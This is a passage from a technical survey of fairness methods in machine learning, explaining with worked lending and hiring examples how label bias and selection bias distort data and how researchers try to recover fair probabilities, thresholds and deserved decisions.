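The order of the variables matters, however. Suppose income and savings are unrelated among women but have a correlation of 0.6 among men, and the lender measures both in standard deviations from the group's mean. A woman scores 1 on both. If income influences savings, her income stays at 1 and her savings become 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, where 0.8 is the standard deviation of savings among men with the same income. If savings influence income, her savings stay at 1 and her income becomes 1.4. Both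 orders reproduce the men's distribution exactly, so the lender has to look outside these records to determine which variable influences the other.

*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) replaces fairadapt's random assignment of categories. A model first predicts how likely each person is to belong to each category, given their other characteristics. The method moves these probabilities from one group's distribution to the other's, then assigns categories so that the totals match. If one sixth of the women without a degree should have one in the adjusted data, the method selects those whose other characteristics best fit a degree, and it selects the same women on every run. A lender can explain this choice to an applicant more easily than a random one, but it rests on a prediction about her, not on a fact about what she would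 have done.

The 2026 paper also proves that, with enough data and a known graph, the estimated values approach those the formula would give if the distributions were fully known. Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe their result as one choice among the counterfactuals consistent with the data. When the attribute is race, they interpret the result as a description of how the groups differ. They claim a causal effect only under further assumptions, such as the absence of a hidden factor that influences both the mediators and the outcome.

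### Measuring privilege person by person

An adjusted dataset can also be used to audit decisions. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues estimate privilege scores, such as Amina's −0.67, by training one model on recorded data and another on data adjusted with fairadapt or the residual method. The estimated score is the first model's prediction minus the second's.

The method splits the score according to the paths in the graph. In Amina's case, sex influences her field of study and whether she has a leadership role. Adjusting both raises the real-world model's prediction by 0.37, but the effect of each adjustment can depend on which is made first. Suppose adjusting field of study adds 0.22 if it comes first and 0.28 if it comes second. The method averages over the two orders and attributes 0.25 to field of study, which leaves 0.12 for the leadership role. This average is the Shapley value, a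 rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

The remaining 0.30 comes from replacing the real-world model with the one trained on adjusted data. It may reflect direct discrimination, or a path through a variable the bank did not record.

To show how uncertain a score is, the researchers draw many random samples from the data and repeat the whole procedure on each, including the adjustment. They tested this on 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 applicants. With the correct graph, the average error was close to zero for both fairadapt and the residual method, but their mean squared errors were 0.011 and 0.012, so an individual's score was typically off by about 0.1. Intervals designed to contain the true score 90 percent of the time contained it about 97 percent of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. The intervals account only for sampling error.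 If the graph is wrong or ranks do not persist, the true score may lie outside them no matter how much data the bank has.

On 14,758 mortgage applications from Louisiana in 2022, the average score of non-white applicants was −0.249, meaning that their predicted chance of getting the loan was about 25 percentage points lower than in the estimated unbiased world. The loan amount, the debt ratio and the purpose of the loan together accounted for only about 7 of those points. A bank might answer that the rest reflects credit history, which can't be ruled out because the analysis did not include it. In a regression on all the features, the score was 0.22 higher for white applicants than for comparable non-white ones. The difference was 0.10 in Wisconsin and 0.04 in New York county.

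The researchers also examined records of 22,407 law students and whether they passed the bar exam. Black students had an average score of −0.149, of which −0.111 came through the law school entrance test and −0.022 through college grades. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise entrance-test scores. This follows only if the test score itself helps people pass the bar. If it mainly reflects earlier schooling, coaching students for the test would raise their scores without much improving their chances of passing the bar. The researchers assumed, but did not test, the graph's arrow from the test score to the bar exam.

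### Do the trade-offs disappear?

Requiring a model to treat groups equally usually makes it less accurate. Leininger and colleagues argue that this trade-off disappears in the unbiased world, where the groups have the same rate of good outcomes, so treating them equally is consistent with their actual outcomes.

To test this, the researchers trained eleven models on recorded data. The first had no fairness penalty, and each of the others had a stronger penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person with a good outcome above a random person with a bad one. They varied the test data but not the training data.

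In 25 simulated datasets, the fairer models had a lower AUC on recorded test data but a higher AUC on the true unbiased data. They also had a higher AUC on test data adjusted by fairadapt or the residual method. The researchers found the same pattern in 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where banks had approved 67.9 percent of white and 48.6 percent of Black applicants. The AUC changed little there, partly because only about 5 percent of the applicants were Black.

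They also used the adjusted data to train and test models without any penalty. For the model trained and tested on recorded Wisconsin data, four measures of equality between the groups ranged from 0.809 to 0.891, where 1 is perfect. After adjustment, all four were at least 0.975 under both methods. The AUC was 0.716 on recorded data and 0.712 or 0.713 on adjusted data.

The simulation supports the claim directly, because the researchers had the true unbiased outcomes. In Wisconsin, "accuracy" meant agreement with outcomes that the adjustment methods had produced. The rising AUC suggests that the adjusted outcomes no longer depend on race, but Leininger and colleagues treat it as a sign that the methods approximate the unbiased world. Suppose a program replaced each Black applicant's loan details and outcome with those of a randomly chosen white applicant of the same age and sex. The groups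 would then match, and the program would pass all of these tests, even though the new records would contain no information about the Black applicants beyond their age and sex. The tests can detect a remaining difference between the groups, but not whether each person received the right values.

The trade-off remained when the models were tested on recorded outcomes. How much this matters depends on what the outcome measures. The Wisconsin file records whether a bank granted the loan, so a lower AUC means that a model predicts the banks' past decisions less accurately, which is no loss if those decisions were unfair. If the file recorded repayment instead, a lower AUC would mean that the lender was worse at predicting who will repay and would have to accept more defaults or make fewer loans.

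## Recovering fair label probabilities when bias depends only on group and label

A lender who accepts his applicants' incomes and schooling as they stand has less to correct. The bias may be only in the labels, such as the recorded judgments of who is creditworthy, or in how people were selected into his files. He wants to know each applicant's fair probability, the chance that someone with her features and group would have the good label if the data had neither bias. He can try to estimate it without a causal graph, but he has to assume something about how the bias works.

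Favier and colleagues assume that bias depends only on a person's group and true label. If an employer overlooks a third of qualified women, for example, he overlooks a third of those with a bachelor's degree and a third of those with a doctorate. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is a large simplification, but it lets them derive exact formulas for how bias changes the label probabilities.

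### A straight line and a multiple of the odds

Take 100 women with identical features, 60 of whom deserve the good label. Suppose the bank gives the bad label to 20 percent of the women who deserve the good one, and the good label to 5 percent of those who don't. The files then contain 48 + 2 = 50 good labels. If f is the fair probability, m the share of deserving women whom the bank misses, and u the share of undeserving women whom it upgrades, then

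recorded probability = (1 − m) × f + u × (1 − f) = u + (1 − m − u) × f.

Since m and u are the same for all women, whatever their features, label bias makes a woman's recorded probability a linear function of her fair probability. The recorded probability is u for women who certainly don't deserve the label and 1 − m for women who certainly do. A separate linear function applies to men.

Selection bias leaves the labels correct but removes people. Suppose that 60 of the 100 women would repay and 40 would default, and that the file contains all of the defaulters but only half of the others. The odds of repayment fall from 60 to 40 in the population to 30 to 40 in the file, or from 1.5 to 0.75. In general,

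recorded odds = δ × fair odds,

where δ is the share of people with good labels who enter the file, divided by the same share for people with bad labels. Each group has its own δ, which again is the same for all features.

If the data underrepresents a group equally across labels, δ is 1 and the label probabilities don't change. This fits the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), where flipping the disadvantaged group's favorable labels produced much less fair models than shrinking the group's share of the data.

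A lender who knew m and u, or δ, could invert either formula to get the fair probabilities. The files do not contain these numbers, so the lender must assume something about the fair world. One possible assumption is statistical parity, which means that the same share of each group deserves the good label.

### Two small datasets

Favier and colleagues invented two datasets to show how much that premise can achieve. In the first, 100 people have a degree and a good or bad label:

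| Highest degree | Men with a good label | Women with a good label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |

Could label bias have produced these figures from a world in which men and women deserve good labels equally often? If so, every recorded probability for men must lie between u and 1 − m. Men with a bachelor's degree never have a good label, so u is 0, and men with a doctorate always have one, so m is 0. The men's labels are therefore correct, and their fair rate is 45/63, or 5/7.

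For women, u is also 0, because no woman with a bachelor's degree has a good label. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a good label, so m can be at most 1/3. The women's fair rate is 10/37 divided by 1 − m, so it lies between 10/37 and 15/37, or 27 to 41 percent. The men's rate is 5/7, or 71 percent. No single rate fits both groups, so equal rates and label bias cannot both hold for these data. Favier and colleagues say only that the combination is improbable, because a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the true probabilities.

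The calculation also assumes that a good label is more common among people who deserve it than among people who don't. If somebody had reversed every man's label, the men's fair rate would be 2/7, which is within the women's range. This reversal is as far-fetched as the income model in which the best-paid women would be the worst-paid men, but the records don't rule out either one.

The first dataset is consistent with the rival premise that men and women with the same degree deserve the good label equally often. At every degree, the women's recorded rate is two thirds of the men's. Since the men's labels are correct, the fair probabilities for both groups are the men's recorded rates, and the employer missed a third of the deserving women. The same 100 records contradict the other premise, but under this one they fully determine the unbiased world.

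The second dataset, with 30 men and 30 women at each degree, gives the opposite results. Men and women have the same recorded rate of good labels at the bachelor's and doctoral levels, but at the master's level the men's rate is twice the women's. No straight line relates the two sets of rates, so the rival premise fails. The men's records are consistent with any fair rate from 1/3 to 5/6 and the women's with any from 1/6 to 2/3, so the two groups can have equal fair rates anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

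The fair probabilities at the two ends of this range are very different. Here is one possible world for each:

| | Recorded | If the fair rate is 1/3 | If the fair rate is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, bachelor's | 1/3 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Men, master's | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Men, doctorate | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Women, bachelor's | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Women, master's | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Women, doctorate | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1 |

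In the world with the lower rate, the employer gave a good label to everyone who deserved one, but also to a third of the undeserving men and a sixth of the undeserving women. In the other world, he gave no undeserving person a good label, but he gave a bad label to a sixth of the deserving men and a third of the deserving women. If he wants to hire everyone whose fair probability is above one half, he should hire only the women with doctorates in the first world, and also the men with master's degrees or doctorates in the second.

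More assumptions narrow the range. If he is sure that he never upgraded anyone, the fair rate lies between 5/9 and 2/3. If he also trusts all of the men's labels, it is 5/9. He might do better to re-examine a sample of the people he labelled to estimate m and u. An extra variable of the right kind can also narrow the range to a single value.

### A gap that the correct model should show

Selection bias is harder to detect. Favier and colleagues prove that any recorded data could have come from a world with equal rates, because some choice of δ for each group can always make the rates equal. The rival premise can still be tested because it requires the women's odds to be the same multiple of the men's at every value of the features.

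A lender who somehow recovered the correct model might still conclude that he had failed. Suppose that 100 women with a degree and 100 without one want loans, and that 80 of the first group and 20 of the second would repay. The men are just like them, so half of each sex would repay. The file contains all the men, but only half of the women who would repay:

| Women | Would repay, in the file | Would default, in the file | Correct prediction |
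|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 40 | 20 | 80 percent |
| Without a degree | 10 | 80 | 20 percent |

The correct model gives the 60 women with a degree a probability of 80 percent and the other 90 a probability of 20 percent. Its average prediction is 44 percent for the women in the file and 50 percent for the men. This gap of 6 points arises even though the model's probabilities are correct for everyone and the groups are equal in the population. The women missing from the file are mainly those with degrees, so the women who remain are less likely to repay, on average, than the men.

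A model that the lender trains to have no gap on this file will have to overestimate women or underestimate men. Favier and colleagues use this result to explain the experiments by Wick and others in which fairness constraints improved accuracy on unbiased data. Label bias does not change anyone's features, so a gap measured on the biased file is the same as one measured in the fair world, and removing it moves the model in the right direction. Under selection bias, the constrained models overcorrected. One did not, because the researchers measured its gap on a separate, unbiased sample of people. That sample needed no labels, so a lender might obtain a similar one from a census.

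Reweighing, an older method by Kamiran and Calders, suits selection bias better. It weights each combination of group and label so that every group has the same weighted share of good labels. This multiplies each group's odds of a good label by a constant, which is the reverse of what selection bias does. It restores the fair odds exactly only if the file's overall share of good labels is right. In the example, that share is 150 out of 350, or 43 percent, so reweighing would give both sexes a 43 percent share of good labels instead of the fair 50 percent.

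When Favier and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data, reweighing worked less well against selection bias than their theory predicted. They suspect that the random forest they trained responds weakly to weights, but they have no firm explanation. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if a second model can guess people's group from its predictions, worked best against label bias and poorly against selection bias, as the theory predicts.

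Real data may violate the assumption behind δ. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) consider a university that sees grades only for the students it admits. Because admission depends partly on school results, who appears in the data depends on features as well as on group and label, and no single multiple of the odds describes the distortion. The usual remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of admission, and to give more weight to admitted students who were unlikely to get in. These weights can be very large, which makes the results unstable. Rateike and colleagues reduce this instability by also learning from the features of rejected applicants.

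### Thresholds, and the order of people within a group

Both formulas keep the members of a group in order. If one woman has a higher fair probability than another, she also has a higher recorded one, provided that labels are not mostly reversed. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that label bias, selection bias and mixtures of the two all have the form

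recorded = (P × f + Q) / (R × f + S),

with constants P, Q, R and S for each group that make the recorded value rise with f.

The lender can therefore skip the conversion to fair probabilities. Approving every woman whose fair probability is above one half is the same as approving every woman above some other threshold on the recorded scale. He needs only two thresholds, one for women and one for men, although the second dataset shows that he may be unable to work out what they should be.

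Earlier researchers had proved that separate thresholds are the most accurate way to satisfy common fairness constraints, but they measured accuracy on recorded labels. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, ask when separate thresholds are also best in the fair world. By "best" they mean that no other decision rule treats more of the deserving people correctly without treating fewer of the undeserving people correctly. They prove that thresholds on recorded probabilities can reproduce every best rule if and only if two conditions hold:

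- Within each group, a person whose fair probability is no higher than another's never has the higher recorded probability.
- Anyone with a recorded probability of 0 or 1 has the same fair probability.

The first condition is the most important, and thresholds require it because it prevents bias from reordering people. Suppose bias gives a woman with a fair probability of 0.4 a higher recorded score than a woman with 0.6. A fair lender with a threshold of 0.5 would approve only the second woman, but any threshold on the recorded scores that approves her also approves the first.

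Favier and Calders illustrate the use of thresholds with people's chances of obtaining a PhD, which depend on how many languages they speak and whether they are religious:

| Languages | Not religious, fair and recorded | Religious, fair | Religious, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 percent | 1 percent | 0 percent |
| Two | 2 percent | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| Three | 4 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent |

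If each combination is equally common, both groups have the same average chance in the fair world. In the recorded world, prejudice in universities discourages religious people from applying. A scholarship committee that selects everyone with a recorded chance of at least 2 percent would accept a non-religious person who speaks two languages and reject a religious one, although the religious person has the higher fair chance. If the committee lowers the threshold to 1 percent for religious people, it selects everyone who speaks at least two languages, and these are exactly the people with a fair chance of at least 2 percent.

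Strictly, the example breaks both conditions of the theorem. Religious people who speak two languages have the same fair chance as those who speak three but a different recorded chance, so a lottery that treated them alike would look wasteful on the recorded figures. Religious people who speak one language have a recorded chance of 0 but a fair chance of 1 percent. The example does satisfy a companion condition, which Favier and Calders call "Double Standard", under which a higher recorded chance never goes with a lower fair one.

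They show that several other beliefs about fairness also commit people to assuming that bias preserves everyone's ranking. One is that any improvement in accuracy within a single group, measured on the recorded data, also improves fairness. Someone who picks the most accurate of several equally fair models is relying on a belief of this kind. That belief could easily be false. A CV-screening model that favours men may score a man who writes about himself as "he" higher than one who writes "I", because the first man's sex is easier to detect.

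### Evidence that fairness methods reorder people

If bias preserves the ranking of people within each group, a fairness method does not need to change that ranking. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, tested whether popular methods preserve it. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven methods with default settings, and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after.

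Three of the methods adjust only the final decisions, so the scores kept their order. One of the three, however, chooses at random whose decision to change, so a person with a high score can lose a place to someone in the same group with a low one. The other four change the data or the training. These are their correlations within groups on the Adult income data and on data about who passes the American bar exam:

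| Method | Women, Adult | Men, Adult | Non-white, bar exam | White, bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.74 |

The first method, which recodes people's features to hide their group, removed almost all of the original ranking on the Adult data. A woman who earned more than $50,000 had a 50.1 percent chance of scoring above one who earned less, down from 81.1 percent under the original network. The Meta Fair Classifier, which trains a model to meet a chosen fairness measure, nearly reversed the ranking of bar candidates. Even the Disparate Impact Remover, which keeps people's order on each feature it adjusts, changed their order on the final score.

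Some of this may be ordinary noise, because two networks trained on slightly different data will disagree about close cases. Noise could explain a correlation of 0.9, but the values near zero and below are much too low for that.

Favier and Calders conclude that many of these methods are inconsistent. They are designed to find the most accurate model that satisfies a constraint, which makes sense if bias preserves the order of people within each group, but the resulting models change that order. Reordering people would be welcome if bias had put them in the wrong order. But a method would then need information about which people bias had moved, and Goethals and colleagues point out that the methods they tested do not explicitly assume any bias within groups. For a lender who believes that bias preserves order, separate thresholds are simpler and easier to explain to an applicant.

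### When a fairness constraint finds the best rule

A lender still has to choose the thresholds. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, describe a case in which he can choose them correctly without knowing how biased his data are. He does this by imposing a fairness constraint called equal opportunity, which requires him to approve the same share of the people with good labels in each group.

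The assumptions are strong: the men's data are correct, and the best rule approves the same share of men and women and has the same error rate, η, for both, with errors spread evenly over people with different features. Men and women therefore deserve the good label equally often. The women's data may be biased in two ways. Women with good labels stay in the data with probability β₊, and women with bad labels stay with probability β₋. Each remaining good label is then changed to bad with probability ν.

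Equal opportunity works here because the bias strikes deserving women regardless of their features. Those who still have good labels are a random sample of all deserving women, so the best rule approves the same share of them as before, and it still satisfies the constraint on the biased file. The lender must also find that no other permitted rule makes fewer recorded errors. If r is the share of women in the population, this is true when

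(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than refusing everybody, and the second means that it has fewer than approving everybody.

Suppose the best rule would approve 300 men and 100 women, and 80 percent of each group would repay. The bank wrongly records half of the women who repay as defaulters, so its files contain 40 good and 60 bad labels for these women. A lender who minimises recorded errors without any constraint will refuse all the women, because that produces 20 fewer errors than approving them. Under equal opportunity, he would have to refuse the 300 men as well, of whom 240 repay and 60 default, which would add 180 errors. He therefore approves both groups, as the best rule does.

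There have to be enough men, because the men's correct records keep him from refusing the women. If women made up more than three quarters of the applicants, he would make fewer recorded errors by refusing everyone. Blum and Stangl calculate that when women are at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, the constraint succeeds however strong the bias is, as long as some good labels remain.

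Other remedies work in fewer cases:

- **Equalized odds** also requires equal approval rates among people with bad labels. It succeeds when women are missing from the file, but not when their labels are wrong. Approving a good customer whom the bank recorded as a defaulter then counts as an error, and the best rule makes more such errors for women.
- **Demographic parity** fails when women are missing. If half of each sex would repay and half of those women are absent, a perfect rule approves a third of the women in the file and half of the men.
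- **Reweighting** the women's good labels to match the men's rate corrects either kind of bias alone, but can miss a combination. Suppose 20 of 80 women would repay. If two thirds of the defaulters vanish and half of the good labels turn bad, the file has 10 good labels among 40 women. The rate is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet the women who would repay now have as many bad labels as good ones, and the lender has no reason to approve them.

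Blum and Stangl also consider demographic parity inadequate against wrong labels, which seems too strong. Changing a label does not change a woman's features, so the best rule still approves equal shares of men and women. In the example with 400 applicants, a lender bound by parity would weigh the same 20 errors against the same 180 and choose the same rule. Favier and colleagues likewise find that removing the gap is the right response to label bias.

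Sharma and Deshpande show that the two inequalities are also necessary in Blum and Stangl's setting, so equal opportunity fails whenever either inequality is violated. They also let the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the groups still deserve good labels equally often. The same inequalities, computed with that limit, are then enough for recovery. Both papers assume that bias doesn't depend on people's features. If a bank mislabelled mainly women with low incomes, this would distort the share that the constraint equalises, and the lender would choose the wrong rule.

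### Reweighting labels towards the truth

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume instead that the person assigning the labels tries to be accurate but is prejudiced. In their model, the true labels satisfy a fairness constraint exactly, and the recorded labels violate it by some amount. Of all the possible labels that violate it by that amount, the recorded ones are closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

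If the constraint is demographic parity, these assumptions imply that the recorded odds are the true odds times a constant for each group. Jiang and Nachum call this label bias, but it has the same form as selection bias in the model of Favier and colleagues. Its effect differs from that of overlooking deserving people at random, most of all in clear cases. Suppose one woman has a fair probability of 50 percent and another of 99 percent. Halving the odds lowers these to 33 and 98 percent, while an employer who missed a third of deserving women at random would lower them to 33 and 66 percent. Scaled odds are probably the better model for an assessor who gives men the benefit of the doubt, while random misses are probably the better model for a clerk who loses women's files.

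Because the bias multiplies the odds, weighting the training examples can undo it. The algorithm trains a model and measures the gap in its predictions. It then gives more weight to good labels and less to bad ones in the group that receives too few good predictions, and repeats the process several times. With the right weights, training on the recorded labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, though with a somewhat different mix of people. Jiang and Nachum note that their method changes no labels, which may matter legally because altering labels could count as training on falsified data.

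The method chooses the weights that remove the gap between men and women, so it assumes that the true labels have no gap. If women deserve good labels more or less often than men, the method will correct too much or too little.

On the Adult data, the method reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the share of wrong predictions, measured against the recorded labels, rose from 14.2 to 16.5 percent. To test the method against true labels, Jiang and Nachum used images of handwritten digits, relabelled a random 20 percent of the training images as 2, and set 10 percent as the share of predictions that should be 2. The method classified 96.2 percent of new images correctly, compared with 88.2 percent for an ordinary model and 97.9 percent for one trained on the true labels.

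The random relabelling did not follow the researchers' model of bias, so the method apparently tolerates some departure from its assumptions. But the test was easy. At least four fifths of the images of each digit kept their correct label, so the most common label for any kind of image was still correct. The researchers also knew how many of the digits were really 2s, whereas a lender does not know how many women deserve a loan.

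## Recovering the deserved decision with an auxiliary variable

A bank can sometimes use an auxiliary variable to work out how many women deserve a loan. This is a fact about applicants that helps predict who deserves a loan but does not affect how unfairly the bank treats them. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variable, together with two other assumptions, determines a single deserved approval rate for each kind of applicant, whereas Favier and colleagues could sometimes find only a range.

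Zhang and colleagues then have the lender's model predict the deserved decision, using only characteristics other than the protected attribute, rather than predict the recorded decision under a fairness constraint. They need no constraint, so they give up no accuracy in predicting what people deserve. The idea comes from philosophers who hold that treatment is fair when people get what their actions, efforts or abilities merit.

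### The assumptions

The deserved decision must be independent of group among people with the same recorded characteristics. If a man and a woman have the same income, debts and payment record, they have the same chance of deserving a loan. Under this requirement, as under the premise of independence given the features, the woman's income counts as recorded, even if discrimination lowered it. Independence is not enough to define the deserved decision because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a coin toss would also satisfy it.

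Unfairness must also run in one direction. The bank may refuse deserving women and approve undeserving men, but it never approves an undeserving woman or refuses a deserving man. This assumption rules out reverse discrimination as well as honest mistakes, such as a loan officer misreading a deserving man's file and refusing him.

Finally, the method needs an auxiliary variable, such as whether an applicant has a clean payment record, that helps predict who deserves a loan among people who are otherwise alike. But the share of deserving women whom the bank wrongly refuses must be the same with or without a clean record, and so must the share of undeserving men whom it wrongly approves. Both shares may vary with any other recorded characteristic, such as income, which makes the method more flexible than models in which bias depends only on group and label.

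### Four equations for four unknowns

Applicants who are alike except for sex and payment record fall into four groups. Each group could have its own deserved approval rate, wrongful refusal rate and undeserved approval rate, which makes twelve unknowns, but the files contain only four approval rates.

Independence from sex reduces the four deserved rates to two, t₀ for people without a clean record and t₁ for people with one. One-sided unfairness sets four of the eight error rates to zero. The condition on the auxiliary variable reduces the remaining four to two: α, the share of deserving women whom the bank refuses, and β, the share of undeserving men whom it approves. If d₀ and d₁ are the approval rates of the disadvantaged group (here, women) and a₀ and a₁ those of the advantaged group, then

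- d₀ = t₀ × (1 − α)
- d₁ = t₁ × (1 − α)
- a₀ = t₀ + (1 − t₀) × β
- a₁ = t₁ + (1 − t₁) × β

Suppose that 40 percent of applicants without a clean record deserve a loan and 80 percent of those with one, and that α is 25 percent and β 20 percent:

| | Deserve a loan | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean record | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Clean record | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The lender sees only the last two columns. It approves women with a clean record twice as often as women without one. Wrongful refusals reduce both approval rates by the same proportion, so the deserved rate must also double. Among men, the refusal rate is 0.48 without a clean record and 0.16 with one, a third as high. Undeserved approvals reduce both refusal rates by the same proportion, so the share of people who don't deserve a loan must also fall to a third. The only deserved rates that meet both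 requirements are 0.4 without a clean record and 0.8 with one.

The general solution multiplies each of the women's approval rates by the same correction factor K:

t₀ = K × d₀ and t₁ = K × d₁, where K = (a₁ − a₀) / [d₁(1 − a₀) − d₀(1 − a₁)].

Here K is 0.32 / 0.24, or 4/3, and multiplying 0.30 and 0.60 by K gives 0.4 and 0.8. The lender can then solve the equations for α and β and calculate the share of all decisions that differ from the deserved ones. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, that share is 11.5 percent.

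The calculation requires both groups because the women's files alone would give two equations in three unknowns, and the men's files add two equations but only one unknown. Without the payment record, the other assumptions would imply only that the deserved rate lies between the women's approval rate and the men's. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, obtained a range using a similar auxiliary variable, which affects the true answer but not the chance of misreporting it.

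Real files contain few people with exactly the same characteristics, and noisy approval rates can push the formula's answer below 0 or above 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit t₀, t₁, α and β as smooth functions of the other characteristics, keep all four between 0 and 1, and choose the functions that make the recorded decisions most probable. To estimate the share of unfair decisions, they add a correction that cancels the main effect of errors in these functions, so they can compute a confidence interval.

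### Checking and relaxing the assumptions

If the assumptions hold, men's approval rate among otherwise similar applicants is at least as high as women's, and the payment record changes the approval rate of both sexes in the same direction. The lender can check both conditions. If either fails, at least one assumption is false, but meeting both does not prove the assumptions true.

The four equations provide one more check. If a clean record makes people more deserving, it must raise women's approval rate by at least as large a proportion as men's, because undeserved approvals dilute the record's effect among men. In the example, women's rate doubles and men's rises by a factor of 1.6.

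Now suppose that the bank also approves 5 percent of undeserving women. Women's approval rates become 0.33 and 0.61, and the formula gives deserved rates of 0.44 and about 0.813. These data pass every check. If δ₀ is the share of undeserving women whom the bank approves, and δ₁ the share of deserving men whom it refuses, the error in a deserved rate t is approximately

δ₀(1 − t) / (1 − α) − δ₁t / (1 − β).

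Undeserved approvals of women make the formula's answer too high, most of all for applicants who are unlikely to deserve a loan. Wrongful refusals of men make it too low. A lender who is willing to state δ₀ and δ₁ can correct the formula:

t = (d − δ₀)(a₁ − a₀) / [d₁(1 − a₀) − d₀(1 − a₁) − δ₀(a₁ − a₀) − δ₁(d₁ − d₀)],

where d is d₀ or d₁. With δ₀ at 0.05 and δ₁ at 0, this gives 0.4 and 0.8 again. The files do not reveal δ₀ or δ₁, so a sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for several values.

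The auxiliary variable may also fail. Suppose that the bank wrongly refuses 25 percent of deserving women without a clean record but 40 percent of those with one, perhaps because loan officers don't believe the record. Women's approval rates are then 0.30 and 0.48, and the formula gives 0.53 and 0.84. Let r be the share of deserving women with a clean record who get their loan, divided by the same share for those without one. Let s be the corresponding ratio for undeserving men whom the bank correctly refuses. The corrected formula is

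t₁ = d₁ × [s(1 − a₀) − (1 − a₁)] / [s × d₁(1 − a₀) − r × d₀(1 − a₁)],

and t₀ is the same expression with r × d₀ in place of the first d₁. Here r is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8, and s is 1, and the formula recovers the true rates.

The uncorrected formula's robustness to mild violations, which Zhang and colleagues claim, depends on how well the auxiliary variable predicts desert. If the true rates were 0.4 and 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.8, the same difference in wrongful refusals would leave women's approval rate at 0.30 with or without a clean record. The formula would then imply that everybody deserves a loan. The lender would notice that the record no longer changes women's approval rate, but a slightly smaller violation would pass that check and still produce a large error.

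A decision-maker may also reject the assumption that what people deserve is independent of their group. Zhang and colleagues mention Rawls's principle that institutions should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and let the user specify how much extra support a group deserves. If women should have an approval rate 5 percentage points above that of similar men, the original files imply deserved rates of 0.42 and 0.84 for women and 0.37 and 0.79 for men. These rates fit the files exactly as well as 0.4 and 0.8 do.

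### Simulated decisions

In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues knew which decisions people deserved. They made unfairness severe: depending on a person's characteristics, the rate of wrongful denial ranged from about 25 to 73 percent, and the rate of undeserved favour from about 22 to 73 percent. They compared methods by AUC, here a measure of how well a model ranks people with favourable decisions above the rest. With 2,000 people and all the assumptions true, the averages were:

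| Method | AUC for deserved decisions | AUC for recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved-decision method | 0.803 | 0.603 |
| Unconstrained predictor | 0.604 | 0.768 |
| Predictor that ignores the protected attribute | 0.757 | 0.624 |
| Predictor constrained to show no average effect of the attribute | 0.724 | 0.622 |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 0.789 | 0.671 |

The unconstrained predictor is the most accurate at predicting the recorded decisions and the least accurate at predicting the deserved ones. (The paper's table has a misprint in this predictor's name above its results for recorded decisions.) Most of the improvement comes from ignoring the protected attribute, which raises the AUC for deserved decisions from 0.604 to 0.757. The new method's lead over reweighting is only 0.014, even though the researchers generated the data to satisfy the method's assumptions.

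They then violated the assumption of one-sided unfairness by letting 10 percent of undeserving people in the disadvantaged group receive the favourable decision, and 10 percent of deserving people in the advantaged group miss it. The method's AUC for deserved decisions fell only to 0.776. The violation had a greater effect on its estimate of the share of unfair decisions. The 95 percent confidence interval contained the true share in 95.4 percent of runs when the assumptions held, but in 85.1 percent when they did not. With 4,000 people, coverage was 83.6 percent, because more data narrowed the interval without moving it towards the true share.

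### The résumé experiment

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a well-known hiring study, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, usually sending each employer two of higher quality and two of lower quality. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

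Of the 4,870 résumés, employers called back 9.65 percent of those with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. An applicant with a White-sounding name needed to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and one with a Black-sounding name about 15. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference.

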